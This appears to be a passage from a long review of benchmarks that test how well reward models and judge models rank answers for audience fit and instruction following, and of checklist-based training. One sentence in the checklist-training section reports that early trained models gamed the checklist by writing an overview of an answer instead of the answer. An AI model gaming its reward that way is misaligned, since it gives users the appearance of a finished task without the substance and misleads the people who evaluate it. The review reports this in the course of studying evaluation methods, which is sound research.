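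DeepSeek-V3.2 both reviewed the items and served as one of the judges. As a reviewer, it received the intended answer for each prompt and graded how strongly the prompt favoured it. Items usually needed a high enough grade from it to enter the test, though GPT-5.1 could overrule it. As a judge with no hint about the intended answer, it ranked that answer first 46.75% of the time. Perhaps it can recognise a good match when told which answer is intended, but doesn't check for one when the instructions are about accuracy and relevance. The intended answers may also be less obvious than the review scores suggest.

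Better instructions might raise the judges' scores considerably. So might newer models, since the two largest judges are open models from 2025. Neither possibility applies to the ordinary reward models, which receive only the prompt and the answer.

### Rankings that change with the wording

Zhou and Li also measured how often a scorer put all four answers in the same order for a prompt and both of its paraphrases. This is a strict test, because even swapping the two worst answers counts as a failure. Three random rankings would all match about 0.17% of the time.

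Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the most accurate reward model, kept its order in 57.95% of cases. Another model was more consistent, at 60.36%. In their discussion of subject areas, Zhou and Li mistakenly attribute that model's figures for chat (61.90%) and writing (53.66%) to the best reward model. Skywork's own figures were 61.15% for chat and 55.34% for writing.

High consistency is a good sign only when accuracy is also high, because a scorer that ignored the prompt completely would never change its ranking and would get 100% for consistency. This may be why the two DPO-trained models, which were barely more accurate than guessing, had consistencies of 58.76% and 55.87%, about the same as Skywork's.

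Judges that ranked all four answers at once were very inconsistent. Qwen3-235B kept its order 16.34% of the time, DeepSeek-V3.2 10.08% and Qwen2.5-7B 1.64%. Zhou and Li attribute this to the difficulty of choosing among 24 possible orders. But they shuffled the answers before the judge ranked them. If the shuffle differed between paraphrases, some of the instability may come from the answers' positions rather than the prompt's wording.

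Qwen3-235B and Skywork are almost equally accurate on average, but slightly rewording a request for an answer written for teenagers is far more likely to change how Qwen3-235B ranks the answers than how Skywork does.

### Why this is only partly a test of audience fit

*RMGAP* can't separate a reader's level of knowledge from the other things a prompt implies. A single scale can contribute at most 4 steps to the distance between two profiles, so answers that are 8 steps apart must differ on at least two scales, and no pair differs in technicality alone. Zhou and Li don't report accuracy by scale either. Their appendix breaks down only answer length, which rises from an average of 528 tokens for terse profiles to 1,117 for verbose ones. Reward models might be good at recognizing when an answer is as brief as requested and poor at recognizing when its vocabulary suits a child, or the reverse,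 and the totals would look the same.

Some of the prompts also make the task easier by stating the style, despite the rule against style labels. The user who wants the basics of armed robbery asks for "no legal jargon", and the user preparing court documents asks for a "precise, objective definition". A prompt that only mentioned a group of teenagers would be a harder test of whether the reward model can work out what they need. Similarly, Pitis and colleagues found that existing reward models did better with one-line criteria than with scenarios.

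Zhou and Li don't report how often people agree with the intended answer. If people would pick it only 80% of the time, some of Skywork's errors would be reasonable disagreements. Language models wrote both the prompts and the answers, other language models did most of the checking, and no teenager read the explanation written for teenagers. By comparison, Pitis and colleagues checked 100 of their scenario examples and found that human choices matched the labels 95% of the time. Existing reward models matched the labels only 75% to 77% of the time on the same kind of example, so most of the models' errors were clearly mistakes rather than reasonable disagreements.

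Zhou and Li didn't use any of these scores to train a language model. The four answers also differ more from one another than those a reward model would normally compare. When developers sample several answers to a prompt that mentions teenagers, most will already be aimed at teenagers. The differences in fit are then smaller and probably harder to detect, but choosing the wrong answer does less harm.

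Training on reversed pairs could raise these scores, as it did for Pitis and colleagues. *RMGAP* suits similar training because each answer is preferred under some prompts and rejected under others, but anyone who trained on it would need a new test afterwards.

### Other tests that vary the user

Several newer tests concern what a particular user wants, which is close to audience fit but not the same. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 questions, each with a list of what the user hoped the answer would cover. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer to each question that met these criteria and one that deliberately avoided them. Gemini 3 Flash also had the highest accuracy in any subject area at picking the answer that met the criteria, 75.94%.

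In the main test, however, the scorers get no information about the user. They still beat 50%, so the answer tailored to the user is often the better answer for people in general. Ma and colleagues attribute this to an overlap between personal and universal criteria. Their human raters also found the tailored answers more helpful, with averages between 4.89 and 4.97 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.30 to 4.55 for the others. In *RMGAP*, by contrast, an answer gains no advantage from being better in general, because each answer is wrong for three of the four prompts.

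Their most useful result for audience fit came from adding information about the user. Accuracy fell when the researchers pasted in up to ten of the user's earlier questions and comments. They then trained a separate model to turn that history into a list of likely criteria, and accuracy recovered, often exceeding the original level. A reward model may apply a stated need much better than it can infer one. If so, stating criteria such as "short sentences, no medical terms" would work better than relying on the model to infer them from a child's previous questions.

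Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, kept the answer the same and changed the user's psychological profile. Reward models scored the same answer differently for different users, and they disagreed about which users got the higher scores. One model gave its highest scores when the user was a particular vulnerable person, while another gave its lowest scores for that same user. Harry and colleagues argue that training on such scores could accidentally teach language models to favour or neglect vulnerable people.

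This evidence is weaker than it looks, because only the differences between a model's scores for different answers are meaningful. Two reward models can give very different scores under an anxious user's profile and still agree on which answer suits that user best. The profiles also describe only emotional state and personality, and a writer needs to know more than that about a reader.

*RoleRMBench & RoleRM* (2025) finds that general reward models generalise poorly to role play in which the language model plays a character. Staying in character is different from suiting the reader, since an answer can be in character and still be too hard for the person reading it.

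Two other studies do isolate the effect of the reader, although they test judge models rather than trained reward models. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026) generated answers from six kinds of tutor, including one who gives rigorous proofs and one who relies on intuition and analogy. GPT-6 Luna received a description of a student and predicted which answer that student would prefer. Two of the researchers made the same judgement on 204 pairs of answers without seeing the model's choices. The model agreed with one researcher 74.0% of the time and with the other 73.0% of the time, while the two researchers agreed with each other 69.6% of the time.

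The judge was therefore about as good at this as the researchers were, but no students took part, so the judge and the researchers could all be wrong about what a student would like. A second judge model agreed with the first on 81.4% of the pairs, more often than either agreed with the researchers on average. Language models may share assumptions about students that people don't. The low human agreement suggests that a test of audience fit needs either more contrast between answers than these pairs had or a target below 100%.

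Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *Who Are You Explaining To?*, come closest to the stroke example. They took computer predictions of a person's risk of stroke or diabetes and had language models explain the same evidence to patients, clinicians and data scientists. Judge models from three families consistently matched their system's explanations to the intended audience, so judge models can distinguish a patient's explanation from a clinician's when asked directly about the audience. This makes it more plausible that instructions about relevance and accuracy held back the judges in *RMGAP*. But identifying who a text was written for is easier than deciding which of two texts would serve that reader better.

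A test of audience fit alone would need pairs of answers with the same facts, length and tone that differ only in the knowledge they assume. The reward model would judge each pair for at least two stated readers, and people from each group would confirm which answer worked for them. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) reverses the labels on a user's past choices, leaves all the text unchanged, and keeps a case only if every user who fits the reversed choices would prefer the opposite answer. A similar safeguard here would keep a pair only if changing the reader from a neurologist to an 11-year-old clearly reversed the right choice.

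## Ranking answers by how many instructions they keep

The answers a developer samples from one model are more alike than those in *RMGAP*, and the best may differ from the rest only in meeting one more constraint. Wen and colleagues built *IF-RewardBench* from answers of this kind. It has 842 instructions and 6,011 responses, with labels showing whether each response meets each constraint.

### Who labelled the answers

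The 842 instructions come from 14 public test sets and a chat platform, and a language model made 100 of them harder by adding constraints. Of the full set, 393 are single requests, 202 depend on earlier turns of a conversation, and 247 include a system prompt. The average instruction contains about five constraints.

For each instruction, one of 16 language models wrote eight responses. Where a public test set included scripts to check its constraints, the researchers used them. Elsewhere, two annotators from a group of 22 students and graduates marked each response against a checklist, and a third person settled disagreements. The first two gave the same mark 92% of the time, but chance alone would produce much of that agreement, because about three-quarters of the final marks recorded a kept constraint. Their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.67.

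### When one answer outranks another

A response outranks another only if it keeps every constraint that the other keeps and at least one more. Write v_k = 1 if response v keeps constraint k, and 0 if it doesn't. Then v outranks u when

v_k ≥ u_k for every constraint k, and v_k > u_k for at least one

Economists call this Pareto dominance. Here is an invented example with three answers to the child's stroke question:

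| Response | Under 100 words | Exactly three bullet points | Suits an 11-year-old | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3/3 |
| B | Yes | Yes | No | 2/3 |
| C | No | No | Yes | 1/3 |

A outranks both B and C. Neither B nor C outranks the other, because each keeps something the other breaks. A simple count would put B above C, even though B is the answer the child can't follow.

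The advantage of this rule is that nobody has to decide how much each constraint matters. A beats B under any positive weights, but the order of B and C depends on the weights. With equal weights, B wins by 2 to 1. If suiting the child counts three times as much as each of the other constraints, C wins by 3 to 2.

The disadvantage is that many pairs are discarded. Reviewers also removed pairs in which both responses broke the same constraint but the loser broke it less badly, and pairs in which the loser was better written. They kept 71.2% of the pairs they checked. Eight responses make 28 pairs, of which an average of 10.86, or 39%, ended up in the test.

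Only those pairs count towards tau, which in the example are A–B and A–C. A reward model that ranks B first, A second and C third gets one pair right and one wrong, for a tau of 0. The order of B and C doesn't affect the score.

### Reward models do little better than guessing

Wen and colleagues tested the ranking in two ways. In the first, a judge model receives the checklist and marks whether the response keeps each constraint, and the response's score is the share marked as kept. In the second, judge models compare whole answers two at a time without the checklist, and Elo, the rating system from chess, turns their choices into a ranking. Reward models can take only the second test because they score each answer as a whole and don't mark each constraint separately.

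| Scorer | Tau with a checklist | Tau on whole answers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.755 | Not tested |
| Gemini-3-Pro, judge | 0.609 | Not tested |
| Gemini-3-Flash, judge | 0.572 | 0.513 |
| GPT-5-mini, judge | 0.519 | 0.456 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, judge | 0.395 | 0.288 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, reward model | Not possible | 0.133 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2, reward model | Not possible | 0.124 |
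| RRM-32B, reward model that reasons in text first | Not possible | 0.072 |

Skywork did best of the eight dedicated reward models, but its tau of 0.133 means it ordered only about 57% of pairs correctly. Gemini-3-Flash ordered about 76% correctly on the same task.

Skywork's 0.133 and the 0.755 for people come from different tasks. The people had a checklist, and nobody measured how well they rank whole answers without one. Twelve judge models took both tests, which gives some idea of how much the checklist matters. The largest drop without it was 0.184, for Llama-3.3-70B. Even a drop of that size would explain less than a third of the gap between people and Skywork.

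The comparison between Gemini-3-Flash and Skywork is closer, but still not perfectly even. The judges were told to choose the answer that follows the user's instructions better. A reward model gets no such direction and produces the same general score that it would give in training. That score is still the right thing to test if the question is whether ordinary reward scores fall when an answer breaks an instruction.

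Reasoning before the verdict seems to help judge models. With a checklist, GLM-4.6 had a tau of 0.422, which fell to 0.284 when the researchers switched off its reasoning and rose to 0.484 when they took the majority verdict of five attempts. An ordinary reward model neither reasons first nor takes a majority verdict. But reasoning isn't sufficient, since RRM-32B reasons before it answers and still came out below Skywork.

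The checklist helps mainly when the constraints are scattered. In conversations, where a constraint may be several turns back, it raised Gemini-3-Flash's tau from 0.460 to 0.599. On single requests, the model did slightly better without it, at 0.589 compared with 0.561. The single-request result may slightly understate the checklist's value, because two responses with the same number of ticks tie and a tie earns no credit.

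Skywork's score on single requests was only 0.153, so its trouble isn't just in finding constraints that appear earlier in a conversation.

Wen and colleagues had each scorer pick the best of eight responses to each of 300 new instructions, then checked what share of the constraints the chosen responses kept. GPT-5-mini's picks kept 85.7% and Skywork's kept 81.7%. InternLM2-20B-Reward, whose tau of 0.040 is close to random, still got 79.8%, because most responses keep most constraints. Choosing with Skywork therefore raised the share of constraints kept by about 2 percentage points over choosing almost at random, and choosing with GPT-5-mini raised it by about 6.

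### System prompts that contradict the user

When the constraint was in a system prompt, Skywork's tau was 0.039, meaning it ranked about 52% of pairs correctly. Much of this low score comes from the 50 of the 247 system-prompt instructions that were taken from IHEval, a test set in which the system prompt and the user often contradict each other. In one item, the system prompt requires exactly three bullet points marked with asterisks, and the user asks for five marked with hyphens. The right answer obeys the system prompt.

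Skywork's tau on this group was −0.489, so it favoured the wrong answer in about three-quarters of the pairs. Most judge models also did worse than chance, although the researchers hadn't told them which prompt should win. If the average weights every instruction equally, Skywork's tau on the other 197 is about 0.17, slightly better than on single requests.

The higher figure is probably more relevant to audience fit. If a homework app specifies in its system prompt that its users are 11 years old, for example, a child's question is unlikely to contradict that. Still, 0.17 corresponds to ranking only about 59% of pairs correctly.

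### Judges miss broken constraints

With a checklist, the judge models were much better at confirming that a response had kept a constraint than at noticing that it had broken one. The measure is F1, which combines the share of real cases a judge finds with the share of its findings that are right. Gemini-3-Pro had an F1 of 0.909 on kept constraints and 0.681 on broken ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 had 0.882 and 0.496, and people had 0.923 and 0.744.

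The scores on kept constraints are easy to overrate. A judge that marked every constraint as kept would get an F1 of about 0.85 on kept constraints and zero on broken ones. It couldn't rank the responses, because they would all get full marks.

Ranking was harder when instructions had more constraints. It was also harder when stronger language models wrote the responses, probably because those responses are better and more alike. The judges in this test date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably do better, but they would also have to rank better responses.

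### Word counts are easier to judge than situations

Wen and colleagues also measured how accurately the judges marked each type of constraint. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect marks and 0 for chance, and which gives no credit for always guessing the commoner mark. These are their definitions of the types at the two extremes:

| Type | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
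| Numerical | "quantitative requirements, such as the count of words, sentences, or paragraphs" | A poem of 15 lines |
| Format | "presentation format or structural organization of the response" | Output in JSON, a data format |
| Style | Writing style, "such as literary genre, emotion, tone, and narrative perspective" | An article in the style of magical realism |
| Situation | A requirement to "respond within a specific scenario or adapt a specific persona" | Speaking as Churchill near the end of the Second World War |

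Judges generally did best on numerical and format constraints. They struggled with style and situation constraints, where the gap between judges and people was also widest.

"Explain it to an 11-year-old" fits best under situation or style, so this result is discouraging for audience fit. But the evidence is indirect, because Wen and colleagues don't report a figure for constraints that name an audience. Their examples of situation constraints describe the speaker, such as Churchill or an elderly person with Alzheimer's disease, rather than the reader. A request for simple vocabulary would count as linguistic, which is a separate category.

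They suggest that a yes-or-no mark may be the wrong way to judge situation and style. Suppose an answer in the stroke example uses short sentences and familiar words, but says "haemorrhage" once without explaining it. Two careful people might disagree about whether it suits an 11-year-old, but they should agree on its word count.

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found the same division when they checked 600 of GPT-4o's decisions, on 100 responses, by hand. They agreed with 90.9% of the decisions, counting important criteria more heavily. The disagreements were mostly about qualities such as completeness, specificity and clarity, and seldom about facts or firm constraints. GPT-4o scored only 55.97% on the hard subset of *RubricEval* (2026), a test with 3,486 judgements of single criteria.

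*RubricEval* also found that judges are more accurate when they mark one criterion at a time than when they mark a whole checklist at once. Wen and colleagues had their judges mark the whole list at once, partly because earlier work had found that this suits reasoning models. Marking each criterion separately might therefore raise some of their figures.

Judges can still miscount, even though they do best on numerical constraints. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, give an example in which a user wants advice on choosing a college and asks for the letter p to appear at least 15 times. One answer contains 16 and the other 13. A judge model that only read the answers chose the one with 13 in all six attempts. Liu and Wang's own judge, which can write and run a short program, chose the one with 16 in all six.

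A program can't check every numerical constraint by itself. Wen and colleagues point out that checking "Generate 10 titles, each no more than 8 words" first requires identifying which parts of the response are titles. A judge model can do that and leave the counting to a program, but it has no equivalent step to hand over when judging whether a response "suits an 11-year-old".

### An older test that reward models now pass

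Skywork's low tau is surprising because the model does very well on LLMBar, an older test of the same ability. Zeng, Yu and colleagues introduced LLMBar in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023). It has 419 pairs of answers, in which one answer follows the instruction and the other doesn't. For the 319 adversarial pairs, the researchers looked for wrong answers that were more polished or engaging than the right ones.

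The best GPT-4 judge got 82.8% on the adversarial set. Judges based on ChatGPT did worse than chance, partly because the researchers had run ChatGPT-based judges on the candidate pairs and discarded any pair for which most of the verdicts were right.

By 2026, Wen and colleagues had measured 88.7% for Gemini-3-Flash and 88.1% for Skywork on LLMBar. So the best reward model almost matches the best judge there, but falls far behind it on *IF-RewardBench*.

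This is probably because the wrong answers contain different kinds of mistakes. For 226 of the 319 adversarial pairs, Zeng and colleagues took an instruction, found or generated a similar one, and used an answer to the second as the wrong answer to the first. A scorer can reject many of these answers because they do a different task. In *IF-RewardBench*, all the answers come from one model responding to the same instruction, and the worse answer may differ only by breaking one of five constraints.

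*RewardBench 2* draws the same contrast within a single benchmark. Malik and colleagues found that Skywork picked the right answer out of four 98.4% of the time in the Focus section, where the wrong answers respond to slightly altered prompts. It did so 66.3% of the time in the Precise Instruction Following section, where the wrong answers respond to the right prompt but break a constraint.

### Scores on RewardBench 2's precise instructions

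Precise Instruction Following has 160 prompts. Malik and colleagues wrote them by adding a constraint to each of a set of questions that people had put to chatbots. For example, they added "Please use an emoji at the end of every sentence" to a question about the origin of the word "politics." The right answer has an emoji after each sentence, while a wrong one has three at the end of a paragraph.

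A larger reward model doesn't seem to help with precise instructions. The researchers trained two reward models on the same sources of preference data, one from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and the other from a 70-billion-parameter one. The larger one had the better average across the benchmark, at 76.1 compared with 72.8. On precise instructions the two were about equal, with 41.9% for the larger and 44.4% for the smaller, a difference of only four prompts.

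Instructions to the judge, by contrast, can raise its score substantially. In *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a language model studied 100 labelled examples and wrote a reusable guide to judging. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 45.0% without help, 56.7% with a rubric it wrote for each prompt, and 76.1% with the guide.

| Scorer | Best-of-four accuracy | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash, judge | 79.4% | Wen and colleagues |
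| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judge with a guide | 76.1% | Yue and colleagues |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, reward model | 66.3% | Malik and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, judge | 61.9% | Malik and colleagues |
| ReVeR, a 4-billion-parameter judge that runs code | 55.0% | Liu and Wang |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judge without a guide | 45.0% | Yue and colleagues |
| Guessing | 25% | |

These scores aren't strictly comparable. Yue and colleagues used 100 prompts to write the guide and tested on the remaining 60, so each test prompt is worth 1.7 points. The judge may also have learned from the guide that the answer that keeps the constraint always wins, which is specific to this benchmark. A verifier would score 100% on all 160 prompts, because the benchmark uses verifiers to label the right answers.

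### Should a good answer that breaks a rule lose?

Suppose the child asked for fewer than 100 words, and one stroke answer is vivid and accurate but 110 words long, while another is 80 words long but dull and vague. Malik and colleagues say it isn't clear in advance whether a poor response that satisfies a constraint is better than an excellent one that misses it.

They avoid the question by taking all four answers to a prompt from the same language model, which keeps their general quality about equal. They checked by hand that keeping the constraint hadn't made the right answer worse in other ways, and they removed constraints that usually make answers worse, such as one requiring each word to begin with the next letter of the alphabet. Wen and colleagues also use a single model to answer each instruction, and their reviewers removed pairs in which the losing answer was better written, which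 serves the same purpose.

This makes the labels far more certain. Zeng and colleagues report that expert annotators agreed on 94% of LLMBar's pairs, compared with 66% and 63% in two earlier datasets of general preferences. But real preference data contains many pairs in which one answer is better written and the other follows the instructions more closely, and a reward model learns how to weigh those qualities from the labelers' choices.

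A benchmark without the trade-off can't measure that weight. If a reward model adds 0.5 to the score of any answer that keeps to the word limit, and the scores of two answers from the same model otherwise differ by 0.2, the one that keeps to the limit always wins. The reward model then gets a perfect result on the benchmark. But a bonus of 0.5 wouldn't overturn a large lead for better writing, just as the request for bad examples usually didn't in the experiment by Pitis and colleagues.

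High scores on these tests are therefore weaker evidence than low ones. If a reward model ranks only 57% of pairs correctly after the researchers have removed most competing differences, a trade-off between obedience and quality can't explain its errors. In ordinary use, though, a model that ranked 95% correctly might still score a well-written response that breaks an instruction above a worse-written one that follows it.

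Liu and Wang settle the trade-off by decree. Their scoring system divides a rubric into hard rules, which an answer either keeps or breaks, and principles, which get a mark from 0 to 100:

score = number of hard rules kept + (average mark on the principles) / 101

The second part is always less than 1, so quality can't make up for a broken hard rule. The ranking therefore depends on which requirements count as hard. Suppose "under 100 words" is a hard rule and "suits an 11-year-old" is a principle. A technical answer of 80 words, rated 10 out of 100 for suitability, scores 1.10. A plain answer of 110 words, rated 95, scores 0.94 and loses. If both requirements are hard rules, each answer keeps one and the two tie.

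An audience constraint is also much harder to separate from the quality of the answer than a length constraint is. Two answers can be equally good apart from one being 10 words too long, but an answer that a child can't understand is worse for that child, even if it reads well to an adult. A plain answer may also have to leave out the names of the arteries and the types of stroke, which an educated reviewer could easily see as a loss of quality. If reviewers drop such pairs because the technical answer seems better in other respects, the test loses the cases in which a reward model is most likely to favour the wrong answer.

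## Training a model on reward scores compared with checklists

A reward model that often misranks answers might still do little harm in training, because its mistakes could cancel out over thousands of pairs. Researchers can check this by training a language model on its scores and testing the result. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), Viswanathan and colleagues trained copies of one language model on pairs of answers labelled using either reward models or checklists. Training with reward models made the language model's answers win more comparisons but satisfy some kinds of constraints less often.

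### How a checklist becomes training data

Viswanathan and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning from checklist feedback, or RLCF. They took 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Four small language models wrote answers of varying quality to each instruction, and a larger one, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, wrote a checklist of the ways such answers could fail. Each item is a yes-or-no question with a weight from 0 to 100. For the instruction "make a sentence with 'dense'", the checklist items are whether the text contains the word (weight 100) and whether it is a coherent, grammatical sentence (weight 75).

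Every checklist also contains a fixed item, with a weight of 100, for whether the response sticks to the request and matches the context, "whether it requires professionalism, friendliness, formality, or neutrality". The researchers added it after early versions of the trained model sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer, apparently to game the checklist. The item covers tone, but not whether the reader would understand the text.

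Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model they wanted to train, then wrote two responses to each instruction. The 72-billion-parameter model graded each response on each item from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged 25 such grades. If a program could check an item exactly, they averaged its verdict, 0 or 100, with the judge's grade. The final score is

score = sum of (weight × item score) / sum of weights

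Here is an invented example for the child's stroke question:

| Checklist item | Weight | Plain answer, 110 words | Technical answer, 80 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it under 100 words? | 100 | 30 | 90 |
| Does it suit an 11-year-old? | 80 | 95 | 10 |
| Does it stick to the request and match the context? | 100 | 90 | 50 |
| Weighted average | | 70 | 53 |

The plain answer wins, although it breaks the word limit. It would lose under Liu and Wang's scoring rule if the word limit were the only hard rule. Averaging the program's score with the judge's also reduces the effect of the program's length check. The program gives the plain answer 0 for length, but the judge gets the length wrong and gives it 60, so the item score is 30.

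The researchers kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item, marked the higher-scoring response as "chosen", and trained the model with DPO. Grading took about four days on eight high-end graphics processors, and training took about three hours.

### Mixed results from two reward models

For comparison, the researchers used two reward models, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, to label pairs for the same base model. The first is an older relative of the Skywork model that did best among the reward models on *IF-RewardBench*. The researchers again kept 40% of the pairs, this time those with the largest gap in reward, and trained the base model on them with DPO.

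They tested the trained models on several benchmarks, including these four:

- IFEval has about 540 prompts with constraints that a program can check, such as length, capital letters or JSON format. The strict score used here is the share of prompts for which the response, exactly as written, keeps every constraint. The loose score allows some minor clean-up of the response first.
- InFoBench has 500 open-ended instructions and measures the share of their requirements that the responses meet.
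- FollowBench makes instructions harder over five levels by adding constraints, and a language model grades the responses. The figures below show how often a response keeps all its constraints.
- AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model prefers the response to one from GPT-4, on ordinary user requests.

| Benchmark | Before training | Skywork | ArmoRM | Checklists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, strict | 72.5 | 68.0 | 70.2 | 72.6 |
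| IFEval, loose | 75.0 | 75.8 | 73.8 | 77.3 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench, average | 71.4 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 75.3 |
| FollowBench, content | 60.0 | 52.8 | 58.4 | 66.4 |
| FollowBench, situation | 78.1 | 74.7 | 71.8 | 80.0 |
| FollowBench, style | 87.3 | 88.0 | 89.3 | 90.7 |
| FollowBench, format | 60.0 | 62.7 | 62.0 | 64.0 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 44.8 | 37.6 | 36.2 |
| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 36.2 | 41.5 | 38.1 | 37.1 |

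Training on Skywork's scores produced by far the largest gain on AlpacaEval and the largest loss on strict IFEval, 4.5 points or about 24 prompts. The loss disappears under loose scoring, so minor cleanup of the output would fix most of the extra failures. These failures matter if another program has to read the output, but a person might not notice them. ArmoRM's loss shrinks under loose scoring but doesn't disappear.

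Training on checklists raised the loose IFEval score but left the strict score unchanged. Viswanathan and colleagues warn that their trained models' scores on IFEval varied somewhat, so small differences are probably noise.

On InFoBench, training on reward model scores helped a great deal, and the model trained with ArmoRM came within 0.6 points of the one trained with checklists. That gap is too small to mean much, because re-running the benchmark can shift scores by more than 2 points. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) re-ran it and reported 76.0 instead of 78.1 for the untrained model and 81.5 instead of 84.1 for the checklist-trained one, though the gain from checklists was about the same.

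Checklists show their clearest advantage on FollowBench's content constraints, which specify what an answer should cover. For example, a user asks how economic data might affect interest rates and wants the answer to consider inflation. Training on Skywork's reward scores lowered the score on these constraints by 7.2 points, while training on checklists raised it by 6.4.

The situation and style scores matter most for audience fit. Training with either reward model made the language model worse at situation constraints and slightly better at style constraints.

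The rise from 78.1 to 80.0 on situation constraints is also weak evidence for checklists. The model scored higher, at 81.8, when the researchers labelled the pairs using only programs, which can't judge a situation. It also scored 80.0 when trained to imitate the 72-billion-parameter model's answers without a checklist.

The drops on FollowBench from training on Skywork's scores also did not grow with the number of constraints. The largest drop was at the easiest level, where the share of fully compliant responses fell from 87.4% to 79.6%. At the hardest level, the share rose from 54.4% to 56.5%.

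### The labels matter more than the pairwise form

The checklist method also trains on pairs with DPO, so training on pairs can't by itself explain why the reward models did worse. The labels on the pairs are a more likely cause.

The best evidence comes from another run, in which the same 72-billion-parameter judge labelled the pairs without a checklist, giving each response an overall grade from 0 to 100, again averaged over 25 attempts. Training on these labels lowered the model's scores to 68.9 on strict IFEval, 76.1 on InFoBench and 70.3 on FollowBench. With a checklist but no programs, the FollowBench score was 73.8, and adding programs raised it to 75.3. Most of the 5-point difference on FollowBench therefore came from giving the same judge a list of specific questions.

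In one of the researchers' examples, the judge scored responses to a request to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish. Without a checklist, it gave 100 to both a correct translation and a jumble of characters from several languages. With the checklist, it gave the correct translation 95.2 and the jumble 0.

Skywork also scored the correct translation 25.5 points higher than the gibberish. But it gave scores of 33.1 and 8.0 to two perfectly good sentences containing the word "dense", a gap of 25.1. A rule that keeps the pairs with the largest gaps would treat that almost arbitrary preference as nearly as informative as the preference for a correct translation over gibberish.

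A checklist can produce poor labels too. When the 72-billion-parameter model wrote checklists from the instructions alone, without sample answers, training on them lowered the strict IFEval score to 69.5 but raised InFoBench to 84.3 and FollowBench to 72.8. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that checklists based on sample answers are more detailed and contain more information that the trained model doesn't already have.

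Liu and Wang argue against writing checklists from sample answers, because such a checklist may leave out requirements that all the samples meet or all of them fail. They trained a small model to reason about the instruction and write criteria without seeing any answers. Training the same base model with DPO on the resulting scores raised its strict IFEval score from 72.1 to 77.1. So sample answers aren't essential, although the two methods also differ in how they judge and combine the criteria.

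The comparison by Viswanathan and colleagues also covers only one 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model and two reward models from 2024. The researchers also used checklists to train a version of the language model without instruction training, which scored only 51.7 on FollowBench, compared with 55.8 after ordinary training on WildChat answers. The checklist judge was much larger than either reward model, but size alone can't explain its advantage because the same judge did badly without a checklist.

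### Scoring the whole answer or one constraint at a time

Bradley-Terry training may still teach a reward model less per example than a separate label for each constraint would. Suppose one answer keeps three constraints that another breaks. The label "chosen" doesn't identify any of them, so the reward model has to work out from many other pairs what made the difference.

Ren, He and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of scorer in *Beyond the Trade-off*. They labelled 50 groups of responses by hand. Each group has an instruction with five constraints and five responses that keep one, two, three, four and five of the constraints. The correct ranking orders the responses by how many constraints they keep.

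| Scorer | Kendall's tau, in percent | Pairs in the right order | Seconds per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, judge | 73.2 | 87% | 35.7 |
| IF-Verifier-7B, judge | 61.2 | 81% | 7.4 |
| Ren and colleagues' classifier | 61.2 | 81% | 0.3 |
| Bradley-Terry reward model | 48.8 | 74% | 0.4 |

Their classifier estimates the probability that a response keeps one particular constraint. Its training data needs no human labels. The researchers add constraints to an instruction one at a time and have a language model respond at each stage. They label the response written after a constraint was added as keeping it, and the response from the stage before as breaking it. To score a whole answer in training, they average the classifier's probabilities for constraints that need judgement with the results of a program that checks the rest.

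The constraints include an "audience-specific" type, such as "Write a poem for a 6-year-old". The automatic labels could be wrong for this type, because a model may write a plain answer about strokes that suits a child without being told to write for one, and it would still be labeled a failure. But overall, the automatic labels agreed closely with human labels (tau of 94.0%).

The Bradley-Terry model did far better here than the best reward model did on *IF-RewardBench*, partly because the answers in each group differ more in how many constraints they meet. With only 50 groups, the exact gap between the scorers is uncertain. The comparison also measures how well the scorers rank answers, which may not predict how well a language model learns from their scores.

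### Training with newer reward models

By 2026 the results for reward models were better, but still mixed. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) used Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model that scored highest in its group on *IF-RewardBench*. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by reinforcement learning and changed only the reward between runs. Their tests included IFBench, a harder successor to IFEval, and WritingBench, which grades writing.

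| Reward used in training | IFEval, strict | IFBench, strict | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 57.1 | 13.4 | 50.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 56.1 | 17.9 | 58.7 |
| Rubric | 64.7 | 18.9 | 57.9 |
| Rubric, overall grade and programs | 69.2 | 21.3 | 59.3 |

Training with Skywork-Reward-V2 lowered the model's IFEval score by 1 point and raised its IFBench score by 4.5, so it no longer looks clearly harmful to following constraints of this kind. But the other rewards produced a large gain on IFEval. On WritingBench, Skywork-Reward-V2 did slightly better than the rubric alone, which fits the earlier pattern of reward models improving general quality more reliably than instruction following.

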